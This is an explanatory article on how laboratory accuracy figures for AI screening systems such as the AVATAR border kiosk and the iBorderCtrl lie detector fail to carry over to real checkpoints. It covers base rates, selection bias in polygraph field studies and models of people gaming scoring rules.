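# Field testing AI screening systems on people who have a stake in the outcome

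## What a laboratory accuracy figure measures

A screening system lets some people through and marks others for refusal or a closer look. Examples include lie detectors at borders, age checks on websites, credit scores, exam monitoring and hiring tests. Many of these now use machine learning, in which software learns from examples which patterns go with which kind of person. Developers usually first test such a system on volunteers who lose nothing if it catches them. Field testing comes later and tries the system where it is meant to work, on people who are there for their own reasons. Buyers and newspapers tend to receive the volunteer results as a single percentage, called the system's "accuracy".

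The AVATAR kiosk is a typical case. Researchers at the University of Arizona built it with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. An animated face on a screen asks a traveller questions while sensors record the voice, eyes and body for signs of deception. Doug Derrick, one of the developers, put its accuracy at "as high as 90 percent in the lab", according to Government Technology's *Border Patrol Kiosk Detects Liars*. In the winter of 2011–12, and again in August 2012, the team placed the kiosk in an office at the border crossing in Nogales, Arizona, where it interviewed 258 people applying for a permit to use a faster lane. These applicants wanted the permit, whereas the liars in the laboratory had lied because a researcher asked them to.

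How much of the 90% carries over to Nogales depends on several things that "accuracy" lumps together, so it helps to define some terms. A *subject* is anyone the system assesses. An *evader* is a subject who should be stopped or refused but tries to pass, such as a smuggler at a border or a fourteen-year-old on an adults-only site. The *stake* is what a subject gains or loses from the system's decision, beyond a token payment for taking part.

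In a *laboratory test*, researchers control the setting and assign subjects their roles. A *field test* takes place where the system is meant to be used, on people who are there for their own reasons. San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018) describes a pilot in an Ottawa airport in which 82 volunteers went through a mock customs interview, half of them told to carry a package of pretend drugs. By these definitions the pilot was a laboratory test, although it was held in an airport. Elkins, Derrick and Gariup (2012), in *The Voice and Eye Gaze Behavior of an Imposter*, call a similar exercise with European border guards a "field experiment", although the researchers had picked the imposters and given them their story.

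The *detection rate* is the share of evaders that the system catches, and the *miss rate* is the share it lets through. The *false alarm rate* is the share of honest or eligible subjects that the system flags. The *base rate* is the share of all subjects who are evaders. Calculating any of these rates requires *ground truth*, which is independent knowledge of whether each subject was an evader.

Laboratory studies have ground truth because the researchers know which participants they told to lie. Elkins, Sun and colleagues say in *The face of an imposter* that most computational models of deception are based on experimentally induced behaviour for this reason. At Nogales, nobody knew which applicants were lying, if any were. Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues therefore report in *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants* how many answers the kiosk flagged,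 but they give no detection rate and leave the accuracy of the flags to later studies.

A laboratory accuracy figure measures how well a system distinguished participants told to lie from participants told to tell the truth, none of whom were actual evaders. The researchers chose the proportion of each group and set up the test room.

### What changes outside the laboratory

The subjects' motive, the population and setting, what staff do with the output, and the share of evaders all change when the kiosk moves from the laboratory to a border. Only motive has to do with stakes, but press reports often treat it as the whole difference between laboratory and field.

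Critics usually start with motive. "If you ask people to lie, they will do it differently," Maja Pantic, a professor of affective and behavioural computing at Imperial College London, told New Scientist in October 2018, in remarks that Gizmodo repeated. Pantic said that people who face jail if caught show very different cues. Judith Edersheim of Harvard Medical School raised the same objection to AVATAR's trials in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *AVATAR aims to be the top technology in lie detection* (2015), saying that telling someone to pretend to be afraid "may not be the same thing as someone who is really afraid". The developers had been cautious too. In ABC News' *Avatar Knows If You Are Lying* (2011), Derrick reported "very good success in our experiments, but that's in a controlled laboratory environment".

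Some researchers expect real stakes to make evaders easier to catch. Computing's *EU is testing AI-controlled border crossing* reported that the team behind iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded lie detector for border crossings, blamed its laboratory accuracy of about 75% on the use of volunteers who lied on request. The team aimed to get closer to 85% by the end of its live trial. The critics do not entirely agree about instructed lying, either. Pantic co-wrote *The face of an imposter*, which calls the usual complaint about it "debatable" because deception involves memory, mental effort and self-control as well as stress.

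Honest subjects have a stake as well. An honest traveller may still dread a refusal and try hard to seem truthful, which could raise the false alarm rate whether or not the detection rate changes. Testing at a real border does not guarantee that subjects have a strong stake. The Nogales applicants took part voluntarily, and the kiosk did not influence who got a permit, so an applicant whose voice set off a red flag risked a few extra questions at most.

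A screening system's accuracy can fall when the population or setting changes, even if people's motives don't. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) reviews the published laboratory tests of iBorderCtrl's lie detector, which used 32 role-players, 22 of them men. The software was right about 95% of the time on people whose recordings had also been used to train it, but about 75% of the time on new people. Both tests used the same questions and nobody had anything to lose in either, so the 20-point drop came entirely from testing the software on people it had not been trained on.

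Small details unrelated to evasion can also alter what a screening system flags. Janet Rothwell, who trained an early version of the software behind iBorderCtrl, said in MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) that it broke down completely if a participant wore glasses. The kiosk at Nogales sometimes registered "yes" as "no", or background noise as an answer. It offered only English at first, and 47% of applicants chose Spanish once the developers added it. A question about other names confused people who had changed their names when they married.

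Screening also depends on staff acting on the machine's flags, so a checkpoint can stop fewer evaders than its machine detects. The Nogales kiosk sent colour-coded results to an officer's tablet. According to the observers' notes that Nunamaker and colleagues published, some officers did not know that the tablet application existed, and one thought "voice quality" described how well the microphone had picked up the answer. In one interview the kiosk marked 16 of 21 responses as suspicious, and officers are unlikely to take flags seriously when there are so many.

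The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes a reporter who answered iBorderCtrl's questions honestly before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. The system judged four of her 16 answers false. The Hungarian policeman who read the result said it suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. The laboratory test had already produced a false alarm rate of about 24%, so roughly one honest traveller in four should expect to be wrongly flagged even without the stakes, noise and nerves of a real border crossing.

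### When evaders are rare

The Ottawa pilot assigned half of its subjects to be smugglers. The share at a working border is likely to be far smaller, so a smaller proportion of the people the machine flags there would be smugglers, even if it performs exactly as it did in the laboratory.

Suppose a system detects 90% of evaders and wrongly flags 10% of honest subjects, and that 1 subject in 1,000 is an evader. Out of 100,000 subjects, the system flags 90 of the 100 evaders and 9,990 of the 99,900 honest people. Of the 10,080 people flagged, under 1% are evaders. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers, 90% of the people flagged by the same system would be liars.

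In general, write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In the example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09%, or one honest subject in 1,100, for half of the flags to be right.

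The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) compares two uses of the polygraph, an older lie detector that records breathing, pulse and sweating. It assumes a moderately accurate test that detects half of all deceptive people. If investigators use the test on criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81% of those who fail are deceptive. If an agency uses it to screen employees, 1 in 1,000 of whom is a security threat, 0.4% of those who fail are deceptive. The council concluded that success in criminal investigations does not justify use in screening, and that each application "requires separate evaluation on its own terms."

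Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculated how often iBorderCtrl would be right when it flags a traveller as lying, assuming the developers' laboratory accuracy rates hold. If 5% of travellers lie, about 14% of flags are right. If 1 in 1,000 lies, 0.3% are. A quarter of travellers would have to lie for a flag to be as likely right as wrong. These estimates are favourable because they assume no gaming (changing one's observed behaviour to get a better decision without changing the fact the system tries to detect).

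Developers can fairly reply that screening is only a first step. Judee Burgoon, who helped develop AVATAR, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that the machine is meant to pick out people who need more questioning, and that humans make the final determination. The system in the example is useful for that purpose. Staff would search about 1,000 people for each evader found if they searched at random, but 112 if they searched only flagged people. Whether that improvement is worthwhile depends on the burden of a search, including on the 9,990 honest people who undergo one. It also depends on the detection rate staying at 90%, and a change in motive could lower it.

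### How overall accuracy hides missed evaders

Suppose evaders with something to lose prepare better than volunteers do, and the detection rate falls to 60% while everything else stays the same.

| Per 100,000 subjects, 100 of them evaders | Detection rate 90% | Detection rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Evaders caught | 90 | 60 |
| Evaders missed | 10 | 40 |
| Honest subjects flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
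| Honest subjects passed | 89,910 | 89,910 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.89% | 0.60% |
| Overall accuracy | 90.00% | 89.97% |

If one person in 1,000 is an evader and the detection rate falls from 90% to 60%, four times as many evaders get through, but overall accuracy drops by only 0.03 percentage points. Overall accuracy counts every correct decision equally, and nearly all the decisions concern honest people. It equals *bd* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*), where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. A change in the detection rate therefore changes accuracy by that amount multiplied by the base rate, which here is 30 percentage points times 0.001. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers, the same fall would be obvious because it would take accuracy from 90% to 75%.

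Even a useless system can score well on this measure. A machine that cleared all 100,000 people would catch nobody, but it would be right 99.9% of the time, well above both columns in the table.

Separate detection and false alarm rates avoid this problem if both are reported for the same machine setting. The National Research Council notes that, for a test of given accuracy, moving the threshold for a flag reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A developer can therefore reach almost any detection rate by flagging more people. In one exercise with border guards in Warsaw, AVATAR's team turned the sensitivity "way up", in the words of ABC News, and accepted the risk of more false alarms. A high detection rate from such a run means little unless we also know how many honest subjects the machine flagged.

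Checkpoint staff would hardly notice a fall in detection from 90% to 60%. They would handle 10,050 flags instead of 10,080, and almost every search would still turn up nothing. Without an independent way to identify the 30 additional evaders who were missed, the evaluators would count them as honest travellers correctly let through.

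## Checking what the laboratory subjects had to gain or lose

Whether a laboratory detection rate holds at a real checkpoint depends partly on what the subjects stood to lose. Researchers rarely report these stakes alongside the rate, but a reader can usually work them out from the description of the procedure.

Most laboratory tests of lie detectors use some version of a *mock crime*. A researcher tells some participants to do something forbidden, such as taking money from a desk or hiding a package in a suitcase. Everyone, guilty or not, then goes through the same interview. This design provides ground truth and gives the guilty participants something specific to conceal. To judge how closely it resembles real evasion, a reader can check the following points:

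- Who lied, and who decided that they would? Random assignment makes liars and truth-tellers comparable, but it also creates liars who would never try to smuggle anything.
- Did the liars have permission? A participant who lies on a researcher's instructions has done nothing wrong and can admit everything ten minutes later.
- What did a participant gain by passing or lose by failing? A small cash prize is not a stake in the sense used here. If only the liars could win it, the system may have learned to recognise people who are playing for a prize.
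- Did the participants know what the system measured, and could they practise? Someone planning a real crossing might do both.
- Did the researchers test the model on people whose recordings had also trained it? Doing so raised iBorderCtrl's apparent accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

### AVATAR's mock bombs and imposters

In Security Today's *Facial Lie Detection Tech Being Developed for Airports, Border Crossings*, Doug Derrick put AVATAR's laboratory accuracy at "about 89 percent", close to the 90% he gave elsewhere. He did not say which studies the figure came from. The patent application *Embedded Conversational Agent-Based Kiosk for Automated Interviewing* (Nunamaker, Burgoon and colleagues, 2013) describes several of the team's tests in enough detail to audit.

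In one of these tests, 220 people each received $15 and could earn another $20 by convincing a professional examiner that they were truthful. During the interview, a hidden teleprompter showed them which questions to answer with a lie. The researchers could use the recordings of only 81 participants, mainly because of sound problems. Stress normally raises the pitch of a voice, but these participants spoke at a lower pitch when they lied. The developers suggested that telling the truth may have been more stressful, because the lies were "sanctioned and inconsequential" despite the $20 reward.

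The mock-bomb test looked more like smuggling. Thirty border guards from EU countries and 11 students took part. The researchers randomly chose some of them to build a fake bomb from a pipe, a timer, a battery and a switch, which took five to seven minutes. The bomb-makers packed the device in a bag with clothes, and the others packed only clothes. Everyone then went to the kiosk, which showed them a picture of the bomb without its switch and battery. The bomb-makers spent 29% of the time looking at where the switch should have been, compared with 13% for the others. The decision rule flagged anyone who looked there at least 23% of the time or whose pupils changed by at least 0.28 mm.

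This rule classified 36 of the 41 people correctly, or 88%. The published table does not make clear which are its rows and which its columns, so the kiosk either missed two of 22 bomb-makers and wrongly flagged three of 19 other people, or missed three of 23 and wrongly flagged two of 18. Derrick told Security Today that in an exercise with border guards in Warsaw the kiosk caught all the mock bombers, with some false positives. Both accounts could be true, because the patent application does not separate guards from students, and the missed bomb-makers may all have been students. The high sensitivity the team used in Warsaw would also have helped the kiosk catch the mock bombers.

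The mock bombers had no stake in the outcome, because the procedure included no reward for passing and no penalty for failing. They also had no chance to practise. The picture worked because they did not know what it was for, and an evader who had heard about it could look somewhere else. It also tested whether people recognised the device, not whether they were lying, so a courier who had never looked inside the bag might pass and a bomb-disposal officer might fail. The developers do not describe checking the two cut-offs on a separate group of people, so 88% is probably too optimistic even for other volunteers.

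A similar test with 29 border guards analysed their voices instead. Sixteen had packed a mock bomb, and the kiosk asked all 29 whether anyone had given them a prohibited item to carry. The average pitch of those who had packed the bomb was not detectably different from that of the others, although it varied about 25% more. Pitch was high throughout the group, averaging 338 Hz across 22 men and seven women, whereas in the $20 interviews men had averaged 129 Hz and women 201 Hz. The guards admitted that the kiosk's stern animated face made them nervous. If experienced border guards with nothing to lose react like this, honest travellers who fear a refusal may well do so too.

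Elkins and colleagues tried harder to create a motive in their imposter test. They chose four of 37 border guards to travel on a visa with a false date of birth, picking those who had said they were most confident in their ability to lie. The four learned of their role the day before, and the team invited them to meet in secret and plan a pretend bomb attack. The kiosk caught all four and wrongly flagged two other people.

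These imposters were better prepared than the mock bombers, but they too lied with permission and lost nothing when the kiosk detected them. There were also only four of them, and a system that detects just half of all imposters would catch all four in about one of every 16 tests. The researchers compared eight measurements of the voice and eyes, then built the decision rule from the two that best separated these four people from the rest. Again, they do not describe testing the rule on anyone new.

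In tests of AVATAR, the eye movements associated with deception varied with the task. The mock bombers and imposters looked longer at the incriminating detail. In the Ottawa airport pilot, the kiosk displayed icons of guns, explosives and drugs, and the pretend smugglers avoided looking at the drug icon, according to San Diego State University. A rule that treats a long look as suspicious would have cleared them. Aaron Elkins, who led the pilot, said that different methods work better in different scenarios, which is a reason to retest a decision rule whenever the questions or pictures change.

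The developers later tested the kiosk outside the laboratory. *From Lab to Field* (Nunamaker, 2015) lists trials at Reagan Airport in Washington and Henri Coandă airport in Bucharest, as well as in Nogales. The talk's abstract gives no detection rate for any of them.

### iBorderCtrl's suitcase test

The iBorderCtrl project ran from September 2016 to August 2019 and cost the EU €4.5 million, according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*. Its lie detector was part of a larger system that also checked documents, fingerprints and faces. Travellers registered at home, where an animated border guard questioned them through their computer while the webcam recorded their face. They then received a QR code, which a real guard scanned at the border to see how the system had rated them.

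O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, explain how the software reaches its verdict. It tracks 38 features, many of them tiny movements, such as an eye going from fully open to half open. It summarises these for each second of video, and a neural network gives each second a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for a whole answer is the average over its *n* usable seconds:

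*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*.

The software labels an answer deceptive if *D* is at least 0.05, truthful if it is −0.05 or lower, and unknown in between. The developers set these limits by hand, using data from the same experiment that trained the network.

Thirty-two volunteers took part in that experiment. Fifteen packed a suitcase with holiday items and answered 13 questions truthfully under their own names. The other 17 received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative. An accomplice of the researchers then put a prohibited item (fake drugs, seeds or a test tube that stood for an infectious disease) in each of their suitcases. Some of those with the test tube also watched a video about turning the disease into a weapon.

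The researchers wrote that these scenarios were meant to vary the "deceptive stakes", but they varied only the seriousness of the story. The paper describes no reward or penalty, so someone carrying a pretend biological weapon risked no more than someone carrying seeds. It also does not break down the results by scenario, so it is unclear whether the more alarming stories made lies easier to detect.

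The liars also differed from the truth-tellers in ways unrelated to lying about a suitcase. They had to recall a biography they had just learned. Software that responded to this effort might do well in the experiment and then miss a smuggler who travels under a real name. The groups were also unbalanced by sex. Seven of the ten women were liars, while 12 of the 22 men were truthful. Calling every woman a liar and every man truthful would have been right for 19 of the 32 people, or 59%. The network could have learned part of this pattern, since Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that sex was one of the 38 features.

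The often-quoted accuracy of about 75% comes from nine runs. In each, the researchers trained the network on 30 people and tested it on one new liar and one new truth-teller. Accuracy was 10%, 36%, 57% and 60% for four of the liars and 100% for the other five. For the truth-tellers, it ranged from 38% to 100%.

Each of these figures appears to be the share of one person's recorded material that the network classified correctly. The 75% therefore only approximates the chance of judging a new traveller correctly, which is how it is usually read. If each person were judged by how the network classified most of their material, the system would have caught seven of the nine liars and cleared six of the nine truth-tellers. It would have wrongly flagged one truth-teller and been evenly split on the other two. With so few people tested, these results could have come from a fairly good lie detector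 or a poor one.

The developers expected a larger sample to improve accuracy on new people. In *Deception in the eyes of deceiver*, Khan, Crockett and colleagues (2021) described a follow-up study of 100 volunteers, half of whom were told to lie about what they had packed. *Detecting Deception*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that three machine learning methods reached 72% to 78% accuracy, and that eye movements alone gave the best result. Tripling the number of participants had made little difference to accuracy, and the volunteers still had nothing at stake.

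### The border pilot and the court case

*AI-controlled checks to boost security* (2019) announced six months of trials at four border crossings in Greece, Latvia and Hungary. The travellers would be real, but they could choose whether to take the lie detector test, and smugglers had good reason to decline. Even a well-run pilot like this would provide little evidence about the detection rate, because it would probably include few or no evaders. It could measure false alarms only if someone independently established which volunteers had told the truth.

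One such case became public, though a single case cannot provide a false alarm rate. The journalist whom iBorderCtrl wrongly flagged as lying four times received an overall score of 48 out of 100, according to The Intercept. She had to file a request under European privacy law to see her result because the project did not usually show travellers theirs.

The official summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, mentions "very interesting and promising results" from the pilots but gives no accuracy figures. In *Parliamentary question* (2020), Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, told the European Parliament that the project would publish research reports later that year. AlgorithmWatch, which obtained some of the project's papers through information requests, found that the operational scenarios and results of the pilots were still unavailable more than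 five years after the project ended. The agency that released the papers had blacked out passages on false positives and false negatives.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, tried to get the documents through the courts. *Breyer Case*, an account by the law firm De Bandt, says that the EU's research agency gave him partial access in January 2019 and refused the rest. In December 2021 the General Court of the EU partly annulled the refusal. According to a press release from Breyer, the ruling let the public see general discussion of whether such technology is reliable, ethical and legal, but still protected information about iBorderCtrl itself, including its false positives, because of the companies' commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal on 7 September 2023, although it found fault with some of the lower court's reasoning. It held that a court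 cannot presume a project has respected fundamental rights just because the project has a duty to do so.

The European Commission has said that iBorderCtrl was only research and that it has no plans to introduce lie detection at EU borders. *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) questions this, citing a document unredacted by Breyer which shows that the lead company presented the results to Frontex, the EU's border agency. AlgorithmWatch also found a project paper that describes the aim of eventually turning the research into products, and a later EU project, TRESSPASS, worked on detecting insincerity from videos of interviews. Techdirt's *EU-Funded Automated Deception Detection Border Security Project Concludes* (2023) quotes the project's admission on its own website that the system cannot be 100% accurate and poses risks to fundamental rights.

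In a 2024 paper that AlgorithmWatch quotes, the psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer criticise the lack of any sign that anyone had tested the lie detector on larger, independent samples before the EU paid to try it at borders. Such tests would have been cheaper than the pilot, and unlike in the pilot, the researchers would have known who was lying.

### Whether a stake makes lies easier to detect

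Wasiq Khan, who helped develop iBorderCtrl's lie detector, thinks laboratory tests may underestimate how well it works. If he lied knowing there were no consequences, he told Communications of the ACM, "I may not reveal those facial, visual, or verbal clues". He would like to train future models on videos from court cases or actual border interviews.

Fear tenses the muscles that control the voice, which raises its pitch. Keeping a false story straight takes mental effort, and so does trying to look relaxed. The software developed by O'Shea and colleagues is meant to detect states including stress, mental load, self-control and "duping delight", the pleasure of fooling someone. A person who faces prison might feel most of these more strongly than a volunteer does. O'Shea and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people reacted more strongly to an animated interviewer when they believed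 a human was controlling it. The reactions that a detector relies on may therefore depend on how seriously people take the interview.

Elkins, Burgoon and Nunamaker (2012), in *Vocal Analysis Software for Security Screening*, ran one commercial voice-analysis product on recordings from several experiments, including a mock crime, and found that its built-in lie detector did no better than chance. Vendors answer such findings by saying that the software works only when the consequences are serious. Researchers cannot ethically threaten volunteers with serious consequences, so by that reasoning no laboratory result could count against the product.

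Trials outside the laboratory can test people who have a stake in the outcome, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik describe two. In an American jail, voice analysis identified on average only 15% of the people who were lying. That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the inmates were answering researchers and may not have had much to lose. The British Department for Work and Pensions tried another voice product on people claiming state benefits, who did have much to lose. After three years and £2.4 million, it concluded that the product was not useful.

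The counterargument is that people with something to lose prepare. The mock bombers in AVATAR's test had handled their device for only a few minutes, and the participants who lied to iBorderCtrl had only just received their false identities. A professional smuggler can rehearse for weeks, ask earlier travellers what the machine does and send someone else if the first courier seems nervous. The National Research Council warned in its polygraph review that people can manipulate the readings by physical or mental means. iBorderCtrl might have made preparation easier because travellers took the interview at home.

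Both effects can occur at once, and they probably act on different measurements. People can decide where to look or what to say, but have less control over sweating or vocal pitch. If so, a real stake would reduce accuracy most in systems that depend on gaze, including AVATAR's mock-bomb rule, and might improve it in those that measure involuntary reactions. This is a guess based on the mechanisms, and it needs to be tested separately for each sensor.

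The largest review of behavioural cues suggests that lies are at least a little easier to detect when the liar is motivated to succeed. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how liars and truth-tellers differ across 158 behaviours and impressions. Many of these had no clear link with lying, and the typical difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, far too small to judge an individual by. Cues were stronger when people had a reason to succeed, and more so when success reflected on the kind of person they were than when it earned them money. Cues were also stronger when the lie concealed wrongdoing.

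This evidence has two limitations. The review mostly compared motivated people in some studies with unmotivated people in others, and those studies differed in other respects. The motivated participants also had only laboratory incentives, such as being told that skilled liars do well in life. Their results show the effect of going from almost no motivation to some, which may differ from the effect of going from a volunteer's mild concern to the threat of prison, with time to prepare.

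Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, pooled studies that predicted lying from several cues together, which is closer to what a machine does. Accuracy was a little under 70%, and about the same whether or not the liars were motivated. The two reviews need not contradict each other, because motivation might strengthen some cues and weaken others, leaving the total amount of information roughly unchanged. The later review gives no reason to adjust a screening system's laboratory figure upwards on the assumption that real travellers will be more frightened.

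Polygraph research is more encouraging for the developers. In *A Comprehensive Meta-analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, Charles Honts and colleagues (2021) analysed 138 sets of results and found that accuracy rose with the motivation of the people tested. This fits the distinction between voluntary and involuntary reactions, because fear directly affects the bodily changes that a polygraph records. A webcam system may not benefit in the same way. Suchotzki and Gamer argue that no behavioural cue robustly separates liars from truth-tellers, and if they are right, there may be little difference for a stake to strengthen.

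### When nervousness raises both rates

Even if a stake increases the detection rate, the system may be no better at telling liars from honest people. Suppose it gives everyone a score and flags any score above 0.75. In the laboratory, honest subjects score 0 on average and liars 1.5, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The system then detects 77% of liars and wrongly flags 23% of honest subjects, which is close to iBorderCtrl's laboratory performance.

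Suppose the fear of being refused entry adds 0.5 to everybody's score. The detection rate rises to 89% and the false alarm rate to 40%, but the gap between the groups is still 1.5. The developers could have had the same two rates in the laboratory by lowering the threshold to 0.25. A report that gave only the detection rate would make it seem that real liars are easier to catch.

To avoid this confusion, researchers often use an index that does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truth-teller. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the index is 0.86 both before and after everyone becomes more nervous. If a stake makes lies easier to detect, the index should rise, because liars' scores must increase by more than truth-tellers' scores.

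### Why field results can look better than they are

The National Research Council used this index to compare polygraph studies. The median was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory results, mostly from mock crimes, and 0.89 across seven sets from real investigations, where values ranged from 0.71 to almost 1. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the polygraph works at least as well on suspects with a lot to lose as on volunteers.

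The way cases enter a field study can produce the same pattern. Researchers can include a case only if they know who was guilty, and they often know because somebody confessed. Investigators usually press hardest for a confession when a suspect has failed the polygraph. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take the test and 60 fail. Half of those 60 confess under questioning. The 40 who passed go home, and other evidence later exposes two of them.

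| Guilty suspects | All who took the test | Those in the field study |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the polygraph | 60 | 30 |
| Passed the polygraph | 40 | 2 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 94% |

The researchers would report a detection rate of 94% for a test that misses four guilty people in ten, even if nobody cheated or miscounted. The test results affected which cases could be confirmed, so the researchers never saw most of the test's failures.

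Field studies of the polygraph can also miss false alarms. When an innocent suspect fails the test, investigators may stop looking for anyone else. The guilty person then never confesses, so the case remains unconfirmed and is left out of the study. Examiners in real investigations may also know the other evidence against a suspect, so some of their apparent accuracy may come from that evidence.

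The council concluded that its estimates almost certainly overstated the polygraph's accuracy in the field. The difference of 0.03 in the index is no evidence that having something to lose makes people easier to catch, because there were only seven field results and the selection process can turn 60% into 94%.

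## Measuring how people change their behaviour to pass

Most lie-detection studies report whether people with something to lose are easier to catch, but not what those people do differently. Research on credit scoring and hiring shows more about this, because researchers can offer money for a particular result and record how behaviour changes. Most of this work is about gaming, such as when a teenager wears make-up to fool an age check or a loan applicant makes extra phone calls because the lender's software counts them.

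The damage depends on how far people shift their behaviour and how much that shift varies between people. The variation often matters more, as a simple model shows.

### A model of gaming

The model comes from Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. Suppose a lender's app counts the calls a customer makes each week and adds *β* shillings to the customer's loan offer for each one. Without this incentive, the customer would make *x* calls. Making *z* calls instead takes time and trouble, which the model values at

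½*c*(*z* − *x*)².

A large *c* means that the behaviour is hard to change. Because of the square, the first extra call costs almost nothing and each further call costs more than the one before. The customer chooses *z* to make the following as large as possible:

*βz* − ½*c*(*z* − *x*)².

Another call always brings in *β*. For a customer who is already *z* − *x* calls above the natural level, it costs about *c*(*z* − *x*). The customer therefore keeps adding calls until these are equal, which happens when *z* − *x* = *β*/*c*. The lender observes

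*x* + *β*/*c*.

With *β* = 2 and *c* = 1, the customer makes two extra calls, gains 4 shillings and goes to 2 shillings' worth of trouble. In general the score rises by *β*²/*c*, so doubling the weight on a behaviour quadruples the distortion. Developers tend to give the most weight to whatever behaviour predicted best in the laboratory, so people have the most reason to fake that behaviour.

Suppose people who naturally make more calls are more likely to repay. One customer, Amina, naturally makes 10 calls, and another, Brian, makes 8. The rule gives 2 points per call, and the lender sets the pass mark at 18.

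| | Amina | Brian |
|---|---|---|
| Natural calls | 10 | 8 |
| Natural score | 20 | 16 |
| Score if both have *c* = 1 | 24 | 20 |
| Score if Brian has *c* = 0.4 | 24 | 26 |

If gaming is equally easy for Amina and Brian, each makes two more calls and Amina stays ahead. Both now pass, although Brian shouldn't, and the lender can correct this by raising the pass mark to 22. If gaming is easier for Brian, he makes five more calls and overtakes Amina, so no pass mark can accept her and reject him.

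Brian overtakes Amina when *β*(1/*c*_Brian − 1/*c*_Amina) is larger than the natural gap of two calls between them. Here that expression equals 3, so he overtakes her. If the lender halved the weight *β* to 1, the expression would equal 1.5 and Amina would stay ahead. Reducing the weight on behaviours that some people can fake easily therefore protects the ranking.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a population in which everyone could game the system equally well. As gaming became easier, their rule, which was adjusted for gaming, predicted just as accurately as before, although people wasted more effort. In another simulation, gaming improved the predictions because the people who found gaming easy were also the people the rule was meant to find. A field test can therefore show that people change their behaviour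 without showing that the system works less well.

At a border, evaders could find it easier than honest travellers to change their behaviour to pass, since a well-rehearsed smuggler has a low *c* and an honest traveller who has never heard of the machine has a high one. The value of *c* also varies between sensors, and is probably lower for gaze than for vocal pitch.

People can respond to a rule by gaming it or by improving. A student can raise a grade by cheating or by studying, but only studying improves what the grade is supposed to measure. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021) credits this distinction to Kleinberg and Raghavan. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to measure the quality the rule is meant to assess after people have responded, because it may have changed.

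### Rules with a pass mark

Many screening systems just accept or reject people, so only those near the pass mark have a reason to game them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which gave a research field its name, models this as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant reads it and can change the features Jury will see, at a cost. Jury wants to classify Contestant's original features correctly, while Contestant wants to be accepted at a low cost. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so someone facing rejection will accept any cost below 2 to get in, and someone already above the mark does nothing.

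For example, a school might admit children partly by the number of books at home, which is a good predictor of success at school. Parents who find this out can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes how Jury, the party that sets the pass mark, can respond when people change their behaviour to pass. Suppose that people who score 50 or more are qualified, and that anyone can add up to two points to their score. A pass mark of 50 would let in unqualified people who start at 48 or 49. A mark of 52 keeps them out, and every qualified person can still reach it, so all the decisions are correct. However, qualified people who start below 52 now have to make an effort to raise their scores, which they didn't need to do when the mark was 50.

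Raising the pass mark also works only if everyone can add the same number of points to their score. If some unqualified people can add five points, those who start at 47 will reach 52. Raising the mark to 55 would stop them, but it would also shut out a qualified person who starts at 51 and can add only two.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is just the difference in price between the starting point and the end point, as it is with books. For costs in general, they proved that no efficient method can reliably come close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and errors in the assumed costs. The researchers used real reviews but simulated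 the spammers' response to the new rule.

### Why retraining may not settle

Developers often respond to gaming by retraining the system on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when this succeeds. The paper calls a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. Gaming is only one cause. If a bank charges a borrower more because its model predicts a default, the higher payments make a default more likely.

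A rule is *stable* if retraining would leave it unchanged, because it is already the best rule for the data it produces. A rule is *optimal* if it has the lowest error once people have responded to it. The two can differ because retraining treats people's latest behaviour as fixed, whereas finding the optimal rule requires anticipating how people would respond to each alternative.

Some systems never reach a stable rule. Suppose smugglers use vans, so the developers train a system that flags vans. The smugglers switch to cars. The developers retrain on the new data and the system flags cars, so the smugglers go back to vans. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example with the same structure. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. With repeated retraining, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

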